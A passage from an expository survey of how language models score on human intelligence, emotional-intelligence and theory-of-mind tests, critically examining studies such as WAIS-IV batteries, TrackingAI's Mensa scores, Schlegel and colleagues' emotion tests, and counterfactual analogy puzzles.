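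Galatzer-Levy and colleagues conclude that the positive manifold holds for verbal comprehension and working memory but fails when perceptual reasoning is included. Their data can't show this, because a whole group can do very badly on a test while its scores still correlate with scores on other tests. Across the six models in the table, verbal and perceptual scores correlate at about 0.5, and working memory and perceptual scores at about zero. With so few models, and so many scores at the top or bottom of the scale, neither figure means much. The study does establish that the models perform far better on some abilities than on others.

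### What an average would hide

Many people want one number for each model, and the obvious way to get it is to average the indices. Suppose a model scores 139 for working memory, 131 for verbal comprehension and 65 for perceptual reasoning. These are the 99.5th, 98th and 1st percentiles. The average is:

(139 + 131 + 65) / 3 ≈ 112

An IQ of 112 is higher than that of almost 80% of people, but none of the model's three abilities is near that level. The 112 would lead someone to overestimate how well the model reads diagrams and underestimate how well it answers questions about a text. Averaging the real scores is misleading in the same way. GPT-4 Turbo's three indices also average 112, and those of Gemini 1.5 Flash average 101, which makes Gemini look like a typical person.

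The average also depends on what the battery contains. The model in the example would average 135 without perceptual reasoning and 100 if perceptual reasoning counted twice.

Test-makers rank a person's combined score against other people's combined scores rather than simply averaging the indices. Because combined scores vary less than scores on a single index, this method would raise the 112 by a couple of points, but it would not solve the problem. The problem is milder with people because their abilities seldom differ so much. The six models had gaps of 64 to 89 points between verbal comprehension and perceptual reasoning. According to the WAIS-IV tables, 0.2% of people have a gap that large.

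### A self-scoring test from 1996

A second study tested many more models but used a much less careful test. Abdelkarim, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Intelligence of large language models*, gave 18 models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro, 14 sections of verbal, numerical and visual puzzles. The self-scoring test was first published in 1996, according to Petrova (2026), in *Artificial intelligence models show massive gaps on traditional human intelligence tests*. The researchers set the models' temperature, which controls randomness, to zero so that each model gave its most likely answer.

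The best models scored an IQ of about 125 on the text questions and about 103 on the visual ones. GPT-4 answered 79% of the verbal questions correctly but only 53% of the numerical ones. No model scored above 20% on the section on finding the missing number in a pattern, and every model scored zero on the section on counting shapes hidden in a larger figure. Larger models scored higher, with IQs of 89 to 110 for models with about seven billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and 111 to 131 for the largest models.

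Both studies found the models weaker on images than on text, but they differ widely on how weak. A visual IQ of 103 is about average for a person, whereas most of the image-reading models that took the WAIS-IV did worse than 99.9% of people. The two studies tested models of roughly the same generation, so most of the difference probably comes from the tests. Norms from the 1990s would raise anyone's score by several points if the Flynn effect continued at its traditional rate. A self-scoring test also comes with its answers, which the models may have seen in training. The 103 is also an average that includes a section where every model scored zero.

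The studies also seem to disagree about memory. According to Petrova, Abdelkarim and colleagues suggest that the models failed at multi-step arithmetic because they had nowhere to store intermediate results. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues put similar models in the top 1% for working memory. Both could be right, because a model can copy digits from its prompt without storing them, but it can't copy the intermediate results of a calculation unless it has written them down. If so, the working memory index doesn't measure the same thing in these models as it does in people.

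An IQ score from a study like that of Abdelkarim and colleagues applies to a model together with its instructions and any other models that help it. One of their experiments tested Microsoft's Bing Chat, whose creative, precise and balanced modes used the same underlying model with different hidden instructions. The creative mode scored up to 132, the precise mode scored somewhat lower, and the balanced mode scored lowest. In another experiment, one model answered, others criticised the answer, and the first model tried again. A large critic improved a small model's score, but a small critic lowered a large model's score because the large model gave up correct answers.

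### An argument that the comparison is impossible

Reddy (2025) goes much further than these doubts, arguing in *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* that experimental results prove the CHC map of human abilities is fundamentally incompatible with language models.

The experiment covered four broad abilities: fluid reasoning, crystallised knowledge, quantitative reasoning, and reading and writing. Reddy scored every answer in two ways. Exact-match scoring gave a mark only if the response was identical to the expected answer. In the other method, a language model judged whether the response contained the right idea, regardless of length. Across 1,800 answers, the two scores correlated at only 0.175.

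Crystallised knowledge produced the oddest result. All eight models in the results got 100% by exact match, but the judge gave them between 25% and 62%. Reddy puts the probability of eight perfect scores on a 50-item test at:

P = (1 / 2⁵⁰)⁸ ≈ 10⁻¹²⁰

Reddy treats this tiny probability as a proof by contradiction that the framework is invalid, but the formula assumes that each answer is a coin toss. If each model instead had a 99.9% chance of getting each question right, the probability of 400 correct answers would be 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or about two in three. Perfect scores are to be expected when models trained on so much text take an easy quiz.

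A scoring mistake is the most likely explanation for the judge's low marks. A response identical to the expected answer must contain the right idea, so the judge should have passed every exact match. Reddy's own example has the opposite pattern from the results, with a model answering a question about the capital of France in a full sentence about Paris, which fails the exact match but satisfies the judge. The judge's printed instructions also assign 1.0 to both correct and incorrect answers, which is worrying in a paper about scoring, though it may be a typing error.

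The IQs in the paper are no more reliable. The judge scored GPT-5 above Gemini 2.5 Flash on all four abilities, yet GPT-5's IQ is 100 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's is 121. Under a second formula, which accounts for item difficulty, Gemini 2.5 Flash's IQ is 81. Reddy also reports that the "paradox" is worse for models with higher IQs, but the paradox index multiplies the gap between the two scores by IQ, so a higher IQ automatically raises the index. Before that multiplication, GPT-5 had the largest gap.

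So the impossibility claim doesn't follow from the experiment. On fluid reasoning, where neither method hit a ceiling, the two scores had a respectable correlation of 0.69. Reddy is right that exact-match scoring can mark a correct answer wrong when a model adds extra words, but researchers can avoid this by asking for one-word answers or by having a psychologist mark them, as Galatzer-Levy and colleagues did. The case against reading a model's score as a human trait rests on the theoretical work about populations and invariance, and this experiment doesn't strengthen it.

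### How public trackers give a model an IQ

Many of the AI IQ scores in the news come from TrackingAI, a website run by the American journalist Maxim Lott. Every week, Lott gives more than 30 models Mensa Norway's online test, which consists of 35 matrix puzzles. In each puzzle, the test-taker finds the shape that completes a pattern. Some models receive the puzzles as images and others as written descriptions. The site converts the number of correct answers to an IQ and averages the last seven attempts. A TrackingAI score is not the result of a battery, because the test uses only one kind of puzzle.

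The Mensa Norway test reports no human score above 145. Lott extends the scale, giving 148 for 34 correct answers and 151 for all 35, according to NetEase (网易). By September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and a version of GPT-6 Astra that read the pictures had answered every question correctly seven times in a row. On the bell curve, about one person in 3,000 has an IQ of 151 or more. But the human version of the test doesn't distinguish between people above 145, so the result shows only that the two models have reached its ceiling.

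Language models' IQ scores rose quickly in 2024. Early that year, one model answered 6 of the 35 questions correctly, about what guessing would produce, for an IQ of 64. The best model, Claude 3, scored slightly above the human average. That September, OpenAI released o1, which worked through a problem step by step before answering. It got 25 questions right, according to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI’s Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test*, for an IQ above 120.

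The Mensa Norway puzzles are public, so models may have seen the answers in training. Lott therefore wrote a second set of questions and kept it offline. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 136 on the public test and 116 on the offline one, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*. The 20-point gap could come from memorized answers or from harder offline questions. In July 2026 several versions of GPT-5.6 scored 136 on the offline test, the first models to pass 130, and Claude Fable 5 scored 130, according to ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026).

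The pattern of correct answers is another reason to doubt that memory explains most of the public scores. Nearly every model solved the first ten puzzles, but only five solved number 35 and two solved number 33. A model that had memorised the answer key would solve number 33 as easily as number 1. The gains on matrix puzzles therefore look mostly real, even if the last few points of IQ don't mean much.

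A newer site, AI IQ, estimates models' IQs from AI benchmarks rather than a human intelligence test. VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here* (2026) describes the method used by the site's creator, the entrepreneur Ryan Shea. He takes scores from 12 benchmarks in abstract reasoning, mathematics, programming and academic knowledge, draws a curve by hand for each benchmark to convert scores to IQs, then averages the four areas. GPT-5.5 came top in May 2026 with about 136. That figure depends on where Shea drew the curves, so it isn't a measured position in the human population. Critics objected that a single number hides how uneven the models are. One pointed out that GPT-5.5 failed half of ClockBench, a test of reading clocks.

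The methods give widely different results. GPT-4 Turbo has an IQ of about 75 on Shea's site and 99 in Reddy's paper, and its three WAIS-IV indices average 112.

Canary Institute's *What AI scores (while we can still keep score)* gives AI systems a "Math IQ" of at least 177 because they got perfect scores in July 2026 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. About one American in 8 million gets a perfect score, and an IQ of 177 is equally rare. The mathematical achievement is real, but the rarity of a perfect score reflects interest and training as well as talent, since most Americans never enter the competitions that lead to the Olympiad. Even a flawless measure of rarity would rank the systems only in mathematics, and calling the result an IQ encourages readers to assume comparable ability in other areas.

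### Visual puzzles in 2026

The strongest current models no longer do worse on matrix puzzles when they have to read the pictures. In June 2025, text-only models held all of the top ten places on TrackingAI's list, and GPT-4o scored 63 when it had to read the pictures, according to Voronoi's *Comparing the IQ of AI Models* (2025). Voronoi's *Ranked The Smartest AI Models in 2026* (2026) shows that a year later the picture-reading version of GPT-5.4 Pro had tied for first place with 145. GPT-6 Astra then got its perfect score from the pictures. On the offline test, the picture-reading version of GPT-5.6 scored 136, the same as the text versions.

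Other visual tasks have improved more slowly. Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026), in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, built a new battery because so many WAIS-IV scores were stuck at the top or bottom of the scale. It has 428 new items in nine subtests. Some of its strings of digits are 1,600 items long, where the WAIS-IV stops at nine. Here are six of the subtests for three generations of Google's Gemini, with the percentage of correct answers:

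| Task | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a word's definition | 96 | 98 | 99 |
| Reversing a string of digits | 39 | 89 | 100 |
| Balancing scales described in words | 46 | 90 | 97 |
| Balancing scales shown in pictures | 31 | 69 | 97 |
| Completing a visual pattern | 29 | 62 | 80 |
| Finding what is missing from a picture | 53 | 63 | 80 |

The 2026 paper calls visual-perceptual organisation "largely stagnant" and suggests that larger models and more training may not be enough to fix it. The scores are more favourable than this description. Gemini 3.1 Pro did as well with pictures of scales as with descriptions of them, and it found the missing part in 80% of pictures, up from 53%. However, the scores are imprecise because each visual subtest has fewer than 50 items. The 95% confidence interval for the 80% score is 65% to 90%.

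Gemini 3.1 Pro was still clearly better with text than with pictures on two of the three visual tasks. It is harder to tell whether it was worse than people, because the new battery has no human norms. A score of 80% can't be converted to a percentile, and an ordinary adult might score 75% or 99%. The WAIS-IV has norms, but the paper uses it only for models from 2024, so the finding that models are in the bottom 1% of people for perceptual reasoning applies only to that generation. By 2026 it was already out of date for matrix puzzles, and the comparison with people needs to be repeated for Picture Completion.

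### Predicting an ability that nobody tested

A battery with good norms can show a model's profile on a particular date across the abilities it tests. The WAIS-IV study can also be used to check whether a model's score on one ability predicts its score on another, as it does in people.

In 2024, GPT-4o scored 141 on verbal comprehension and 58 on the perceptual scale. If the two scores correlate at 0.6 in people, a person with the same verbal score would be expected to have a perceptual score of 100 + 0.6 × 41, or about 125, with a standard deviation of 12 points. GPT-4o's perceptual score was more than five standard deviations below that. Fewer than one person in ten million would differ from their predicted score by that much.

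Galatzer-Levy and colleagues found GPT-4o's weakness in perceptual reasoning only because their battery included pictures. The battery didn't test processing speed, and no edition of the Wechsler test measures whether someone can learn a job over several weeks or carry out a plan when circumstances change. GPT-4o's verbal score predicted its perceptual reasoning poorly, so the only way to find out about these other abilities is to test them.

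## Emotional and social intelligence tests given to language models

Psychologists have separate tests for how well someone understands other people's feelings and intentions, which none of the Wechsler indexes measures. Language models do very well on the written ones. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) report in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* that six models averaged 81% on five such tests, compared with 56% for people. The models clearly know a lot about emotions, but the size of the gap is partly due to how the tests define a right answer.

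### What counts as a right answer

The psychologist John Mayer defined emotional intelligence as the ability to track one's own and other people's feelings, tell them apart, and use that information in thinking and acting. *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (2025) quotes this definition and describes the evidence on language models as promising but uneven.

The TEIQue-SF is a self-report scale of emotional intelligence. People rate how much they agree with 30 statements about themselves, and the scale produces scores for wellbeing, self-control, emotionality and sociability. Researchers have given it to language models, but *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (2025) objects that many of its statements assume the respondent has experiences and a stable self. The scale also shares a weakness with the questionnaires on sexism and racism,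 where models' answers didn't predict their behaviour.

Ability tests measure emotional intelligence by giving people problems to solve. The best known is the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test, which covers four abilities: perceiving emotions, using them to help thinking, understanding them and managing them. Questions about feelings have no objectively correct answers, so someone has to decide which answers count as correct.

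Under consensus scoring, an answer earns credit according to how many people in a reference sample chose it, so someone who notices what most people miss loses marks. A language model should be good at finding the popular answer, because it learned by predicting what people write. Other test-makers ask experts to choose the answers, or derive them from a theory. In a published item from one theory-based test, an unpleasant supervisor is leaving Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker must choose whether Alfonso most likely feels joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. The correct answer is relief, because appraisal theory links each emotion to a way of judging events, and relief fits the end of something unpleasant. Joy is also plausible, however. When researchers asked people to rate a model's "wrong" answers on this test, the raters found some of them reasonable.

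Another, much older problem is the tests' overlap with verbal ability. Edward Thorndike proposed social intelligence as a distinct ability in 1920, but scores on the early written tests of it depended so heavily on verbal ability that psychologists doubted they measured anything else. The overlap persists to some degree in modern tests. Among people Schlegel and colleagues tested, scores on the established emotional intelligence tests correlated at 0.24 with vocabulary, on average, and at only 0.32 with a second emotional intelligence test. Language models do best on verbal tests, so a written test of emotional intelligence favors them.

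### Six models and five tests

In December 2024 and January 2025, Schlegel and colleagues gave the five tests to ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, DeepSeek V3, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Copilot 365. Each model took every test ten times in separate conversations. All five tests describe situations in words and offer a choice of answers. The last column below shows the expected score from random guessing.

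| Test | What the test-taker chooses | Source of the key | People (%) | Models (%) | Guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion understanding (STEU) | The emotion someone most likely feels | Appraisal theory | 60 | 78 | 20 |
| Blended emotions (GEMOK-Blends) | The two emotions that fit a longer story | Research on the signs of each emotion | 67 | 85 | 20 |
| Emotion management (STEM) | The most effective action | Experts | 52 | 78 | 25 |
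| Regulating one's own emotions at work (GECo) | Two thoughts they would have | Research on coping | 56 | 86 | 50 |
| Managing others' emotions at work (GECo) | What they would do | Theory of conflict management | 45 | 75 | 20 |

Every model's average was more than one standard deviation above the human mean. ChatGPT-o1 and DeepSeek V3 scored highest, at 84%, and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored lowest, at 76%.

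The human figures come from the studies that validated each test, although the University of Geneva's press release, *Could AI understand emotions better than we do?*, says that people took the tests in parallel with the models. Most of the people in those studies were students, with an average age of 21 or 22 where the paper gives one, not a norm sample of adults like the one for the Wechsler test. In the second part of the research, adults in their late thirties averaged 62% on the same tests, two of which were shortened. The models would still be well ahead of that group, but by 19 points instead of 25.

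An item from the test of regulating one's own emotions shows a subtler problem. Test-takers imagine that they have just finished an important project that took up much of their time, and their boss complains that they neglected their other work. They are irritated, and they have to say what they would think.

- (a) You should have been better organised and worked on everything at once.
- (b) Bosses are never completely satisfied, and you have to accept that.
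- (c) You remember how pleased the client was.
- (d) Your boss always treats you unfairly, and you should consider quitting if it goes on.

The test-taker picks two thoughts and earns half a point for each helpful one. Accepting the situation (b) and turning to something positive (c) are helpful ways of coping, while blaming yourself (a) and blaming your boss (d) are harmful. Because half the options are helpful, someone who picks at random will average 50%.

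People averaged 56%, hardly better than chance, but this probably doesn't mean they knew almost nothing about coping. The question asks what you *would* think, so a person's answer is partly a self-report, and plenty of people who know that brooding is bad for them brood anyway. A language model has no boss or evenings after work to report on, so it can simply give the recommended answer. The test of managing other people's emotions also asks what the test-taker would do. On these two tests, which are among the three with the largest gaps between people and models, the gap reflects people's candour about their own behaviour as well as differences in knowledge.

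Schlegel and colleagues argue that people often fail to understand emotions when they are tired, upset or busy, whereas a model can give its best answer every time.

### Tests that ChatGPT wrote

In the second part of the research, Schlegel and colleagues asked ChatGPT-4 to write a new version of each test, including the correct answers, and it produced 105 scenarios. To check for copying, they had 434 people rate how similar each new scenario was to each original one, on a scale of 1 to 7. About 12% of the new scenarios scored 5 or more against at least one original. In one such pair, both scenarios were about losing touch with a colleague after a job move.

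Another 467 people then each took one original test and ChatGPT's version of it, without being told that an AI had written one of them.

| Test | Average on the original (%) | Average on ChatGPT's version (%) | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion understanding (short form) | 63 | 62 | 0.42 |
| Blended emotions | 68 | 47 | 0.27 |
| Emotion management (short form) | 69 | 93 | 0.35 |
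| Regulating one's own emotions | 54 | 65 | 0.74 |
| Managing others' emotions | 54 | 49 | 0.42 |
| All five | 62 | 63 | 0.46 |

Schlegel and colleagues decided in advance how large a difference between ChatGPT's tests and the originals they would treat as negligible, and the difference in difficulty fell within that limit. But the average scores of 62% and 63% match only because large errors in individual tests cancel out. ChatGPT's emotion management test was far too easy, and its test of blended emotions was much harder than the original. On several of the blended-emotion items, few people chose the answer that ChatGPT had marked as correct, so those questions may be hard or ChatGPT's key may be wrong.

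None of the other properties passed the equivalence test: clarity, realism, variety of content, internal consistency (how well the items within a test agree), and the correlations with vocabulary and with a second emotional intelligence test. The differences were small, less than a quarter of a standard deviation, but the study couldn't rule out that some of them matter. The university's press release overstates the findings by calling the new tests as reliable, clear and realistic as the originals.

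The correlation of 0.46 is the most informative result. People who did well on an original test tended to do well on ChatGPT-4's version, so the two must measure something in common. Short, noisy tests can't correlate very strongly even when they measure the same thing. ChatGPT-4 could therefore write questions that partly sort people by emotional understanding, though Schlegel and colleagues say test-makers would still have to pilot them and throw out the bad ones.

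Items that were easy for people tended to be easy for models, with a correlation of 0.46 between how often each group got an item right. Schlegel and colleagues suggest that both may use the clues in the text in a similar way. Another possible explanation is that the easy items have the most familiar answers.

### False beliefs and a transparent bag

A second family of tests concerns theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend. In the classic test, Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves the room, and someone moves it to a box while she is away. The test-taker must say where Sally will look for it when she comes back. The right answer is the basket, because Sally falsely believes the marble is still there. Young children tend to say the box, and most begin to get it right at around four. In harder versions, the test-taker must work out what one character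 believes that another character believes.

In early 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 solved 93% of such tasks, about the level of a nine-year-old, according to *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026). For the version he published in 2024, a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote forty new stories, so that the models couldn't have memorised them. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4 solved about as many of these as six-year-olds do.

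Another psychologist, Tomer Ullman, answered the first report within weeks by changing small details in the test stories. In one standard story, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so believes it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the character can see the popcorn and has no false belief. GPT-3.5 often passed the original stories but failed altered ones like this. It seemed to match the story to a familiar type and supply the usual ending.

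*Understanding Large Language Models* notes in GPT-3.5's defence that a system trained only on text has never seen a transparent bag. The model may have failed because it didn't connect transparency with being able to see what is inside, which would be a gap in its knowledge of objects rather than minds. Even so, understanding the story requires both kinds of knowledge.

Larger models soon did better. In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues reported that the best proprietary models performed about as well as adults on a broad set of theory-of-mind tests, according to *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026). *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models* (Krüger, Warner and Vetter, 2026) found that GPT-4 came close to human accuracy at spotting a faux pas, where someone says something hurtful without realising it. The model also scored about as well as neurotypical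 adults on a questionnaire about social stories.

These results didn't answer Ullman's criticism, because a model can do very well on standard stories and still fail altered ones. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested this directly with reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. They gave the models older tests and a new item for each of Ullman's alterations, because his own items were public by then and might have been in the training data. The reasoning models coped consistently better with altered stories and reworded questions. The researchers attribute this to the models finding the right solution more reliably, and they doubt that the models have gained a new kind of theory of mind.

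Ullman argued that GPT-3.5's successes were unreliable. If newer models handle the transparent bag test and similar variations, the 2023 failures are weak evidence about them. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the performance of leading models on these tests as brittle when the format changes. It also separates *literal* theory of mind, which is predicting in words what someone thinks, from *functional* theory of mind, which is behaving in line with that prediction. A story with a question at the end tests only literal theory of mind, which a model can have without the functional kind.

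### Tests that a model has to take part in

The test-taker observes the Sally story without taking part in it. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* that a test-taker can pass by using the simple rule that people look for things where they last saw them. Someone could apply that rule without any notion of belief.

They built a persuasion game to get around this. The persuader has to convince another player, the target, to choose proposal A over B and C. The target starts out preferring C and is missing four facts about the proposals. It will prefer B if it learns all four, but A if it learns only a particular two. The persuader therefore has to reveal some facts and withhold others, depending on what the target already knows and cares about.

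The persuader could see what the target knew and wanted in one condition, but had to ask in the other. The target in the first experiment was a program that answered questions truthfully and changed its mind only when new facts suited its goals, so charm and rhetoric had no effect. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, excelled when it could see the target's state of mind but did no better than chance when it couldn't. People did moderately well in both conditions.

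The result changed when Moore and colleagues used human targets. In one experiment people played the program's role, and in the next the researchers measured whether people's own opinions changed. o3 was more persuasive than the human persuaders in both, and the difference was statistically significant when o3 could see the target's state of mind. Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 persuades people by means other than understanding their minds, such as rhetoric. Anyone who had run only the experiments with human targets might have credited o3 with a deep understanding of minds, so a more lifelike test isn't necessarily a better measure of that ability.

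*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tested models on a related task. They had to plan actions that would leave other characters with particular beliefs, some true and some false, without using conversation to persuade them. GPT-5 completed about 80% of the tasks and beat the human participants, although changes of context affected it more than they affected the humans. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the result for o3, because GPT-5 is a newer model and o3 had trouble finding out what someone thinks but could use that information once it had it.

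Emotional conversation is different again, because there is no single goal to reach. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, tested nine models from 2025 in English and Chinese with 480 items of both kinds. On questions with a correct answer, such as naming an emotion or judging how serious a crisis is, they counted the percentage correct. For open-ended conversations, they compared the models' replies in pairs and calculated Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players by their wins and losses. These are the English results for six of the models:

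| Model | Questions correct (%) | Conversation rating | Conversation rank out of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57 | 1041 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 54 | 949 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53 | 1079 | 6 |
| Kimi K2 | 47 | 1263 | 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 44 | 1164 | 2 |
| Qwen3 235B | 40 | 891 | 9 |

Across the nine models, the two measures correlate at about −0.1 in English and −0.25 in Chinese. With so few models, neither figure differs reliably from zero, but there is no sign that models that are better at identifying emotions are also better at responding to them. Excluding draws, GPT-5 won only 1.4% of its English comparisons with Kimi K2.

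One conversation helps explain why. A woman says she prepared a candlelit anniversary dinner and her husband came home late without a gift, even though he had remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife. The Chinese model Doubao identified the comparison with the colleague's wife as what hurt her most. GPT-5 sympathised briefly, then set out communication frameworks with a list of options.

However, GPT-5's low rating seems largely due to its style. In English it came last of the nine for natural expression but second for helping the user regulate their emotions. A developer might fix the menus with different training or instructions. So the study is good evidence that multiple-choice scores don't predict how a conversation will go, but weaker evidence that GPT-5 lacked the ability to do better.

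Every model did worst on questions about emotions that the speaker conceals. GPT-5 identified 60% of openly expressed emotions in English but 32% of hidden ones, and no model identified more than 38% of the hidden ones. In one example, a senior employee dismisses a junior colleague's proposal as immature, and the junior asks whether he has any specific suggestions. The answer key lists the junior's emotion as aversion or dissatisfaction, while most models answered grievance. Some of these errors are real misreadings, but dissatisfaction and grievance are close in meaning.

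### Faces and voices

Schlegel and colleagues used only written tests. Two came from the GECo, a larger battery, but the researchers left out its subtest on recognising emotions from nonverbal cues. The 81% they report therefore doesn't cover perceiving emotions.

Models have done less well when they have to watch and listen. *E³mo-Bench* (2026) used video and audio to test whether models could judge the emotions people express and those a clip evokes in viewers. On expressed emotions, Qwen3.5-VL scored 62.4% and GPT-5.4 61.7%. The best performance was only 14.63% above chance.

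*Face Is Not All You Need* (2026) made the task harder by degrading the faces or removing the sound. All seven models scored below 50 on F1, a 0–100 measure that penalises both missed emotions and false alarms. Gemini 3.1 Flash fell from 49.8 to 37.3 when it lost the audio as well as the facial detail, so it had been getting useful information from the voice.

People also struggle with blurred faces, so scores below 50 don't by themselves show that the models are below human level. Several of the seven models were small, cheap versions, such as GPT-5.4 nano. Schlegel and colleagues also cite earlier work in which systems built specifically to recognise emotions in video and audio matched human accuracy. Still, these studies show that a model's score on written stories is a poor predictor of how well it recognises emotions in faces.

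### Knowledge of emotions, or of what people say about them

Marcello Mortillaro, one of the Swiss researchers, said in the press release that the results suggest the models understand emotions and also "grasp what it means to behave with emotional intelligence." The paper says more cautiously that the models' answers are consistent with accurate knowledge. A sceptic would reply that the models were trained on an enormous amount of advice, fiction and psychology, and are repeating what people say about emotions. An example in the press release supports the sceptic. A colleague has stolen Michael's idea and is getting the credit, and Michael can argue with the colleague, talk to his superior, resent it silently, or steal an idea back. The correct answer is to talk to his superior, which is also standard workplace advice.

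The crudest version of the sceptical view is that the models memorised the answer keys. That doesn't fit the scores well. The full item lists for three of the tests are available online, while copyright protects the items on regulating one's own emotions. To compare tests with different numbers of options, one can calculate how far a score is from guessing to perfect:

(score − guessing) / (100 − guessing)

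Corrected for guessing, the score on the copyrighted test is (86 − 50) / 50, or 72%. The score on the emotion understanding test, whose items are online, is (78 − 20) / 80, also about 72%. Copyrighted text can still end up in training data, but if memorised answer keys explained the results, the two scores would probably differ more. ChatGPT-4 also wrote scenarios that were mostly unlike the originals, which it couldn't have done from an answer key.

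More general recall is harder to rule out, and it isn't clear that it should count against the models. A person who has learned from novels and friends how jealousy usually goes has real knowledge of jealousy, and tests of emotional understanding give credit for that knowledge regardless of its source. But written scenarios mostly reward the conventional answer, so someone who only knows the convention will get the same score as someone who understands the situation.

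A test can tell them apart by including situations in which the convention is wrong. Suppose Michael's superior passed the idea to the colleague. Talking to the superior is now a bad plan, and a model that still recommends it is just applying the convention. This is Ullman's method applied to emotions, and the results on false beliefs suggest that recent reasoning models would often pass. Researchers could also ask people what they felt during events in their own lives, then check whether a model's predictions match those reports better than a guess based on how most people would feel. Tasks like the persuasion game provide a third kind of evidence, because the model has to discover someone's state of mind by asking.

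Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers used the internal activity of two small models to predict both what a character in a story believed and what was true. This shows that the models contained separate information about each, but not that they used it to answer.

Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, traced which internal components caused a model's answers to false-belief tasks, mainly in the mid-sized Qwen2.5-14B. One group of components tracked whether a representation still matched the current state of the world. A separate, later group retrieved the word for the answer. The experiments also covered outdated photographs, which pose a similar problem without involving a mind, and tasks with no story or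 ordinary language. They conclude that general-purpose mechanisms play an important part in false-belief tasks, but leave open whether the model also has mechanisms specific to beliefs.

A model that passes the Sally test by checking whether a record is out of date is doing more than reciting a familiar story. But the same check works for a photograph, so passing the test doesn't show that the model has a concept of a mind.

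### Where social ability belongs in a definition of AGI

The two frameworks that assess progress towards AGI by comparing AI systems with educated adults differ on whether to treat social ability as separate. Hendrycks and colleagues divide it among other abilities, putting understanding other people's feelings under common sense, recognising emotions in faces under vision, and theory of mind under reasoning. Theory of mind is worth 2% of the total score, and one sample question asks whether a shopper who picks up a can of Pringles is likely to know that the chips inside are mouldy. GPT-4 scored 0% on this component, while GPT-5 scored the full 2%.

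Burnell and colleagues list social cognition as one of ten faculties. They call it a composite because it draws on more basic faculties such as perception and reasoning. It includes reading social cues, theory of mind, and social skills such as cooperation, negotiation, persuasion and deception.

Sahin and colleagues' findings give some support to placing theory of mind under reasoning, since the model solved the task partly with machinery that isn't specific to minds. So does the long history of social intelligence tests that turned out to measure verbal ability. But this placement can leave out part of social ability. GPT-5 earned full marks for theory of mind in Hendrycks and colleagues' framework, yet it came eighth of nine in English in emotional conversation, which the framework doesn't score separately. A system that has the component abilities may not be able to combine them when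 dealing with another person, so the combination needs its own test. Burnell and colleagues' list could include such a test, but they name social cognition among the areas where existing benchmarks have large gaps.

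## Experiments that change the test

Researchers often change one feature of a test and see what happens to the score, as Tomer Ullman did when he made the popcorn bag transparent. If the change doesn't affect people's scores but a model's score collapses, the model was relying on that feature. Such experiments can expose memorised answers and can separate the ability a test is meant to measure from incidental demands, such as reading a picture or keeping track of earlier moves.

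### Letter strings in a shuffled alphabet

If "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", what does "i j k l" change to? The usual answer is "i j k m", because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. The test-taker has to find a rule in one example and apply it to different letters, much as in a matrix puzzle.

In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave puzzles like this to GPT-3, an early large language model. It matched or beat people on several kinds of analogy, according to the history in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026). Webb's team concluded that GPT-3 had developed a general capacity for analogy and wasn't just retrieving answers.

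The alphabet appears in its usual order all over the internet, so critics changed the alphabet. In *Response* (2023), Hodel and West used an invented one and also wrote puzzles that moved two letters at a time. They argued that if GPT-3 was reasoning, its accuracy shouldn't depend on the alphabet. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell tested people and three GPT models on shuffled alphabets. If the new order begins m, q, a, t, z, then "m q a" should change to "m q t", but someone who slipped back into the ordinary alphabet would answer "m q b". Long and colleagues report that GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 all did much worse with shuffled alphabets, while people did about as well as before.

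A shuffled alphabet also requires the test-taker to keep looking up where each letter comes. Lewis and Mitchell checked whether models could do this in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) by asking them which letter followed a given one in the new order. The models were generally accurate. Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that language models could solve the altered puzzles too. Their evidence came from models that could run code for side tasks such as counting.

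The reply suggests that the models failed partly because they had to track several letters at once, which is harder than finding one letter's neighbour. But people managed the same tracking without running code. Lewis and Mitchell had good evidence that the models' skill was more fragile than people's, but not that the models could not reason by analogy at all.

Newer models do far better. Long and colleagues gave five of them 1,200 puzzles each in a single shuffled alphabet. Half the puzzles used neighbouring letters and the other half used every second letter.

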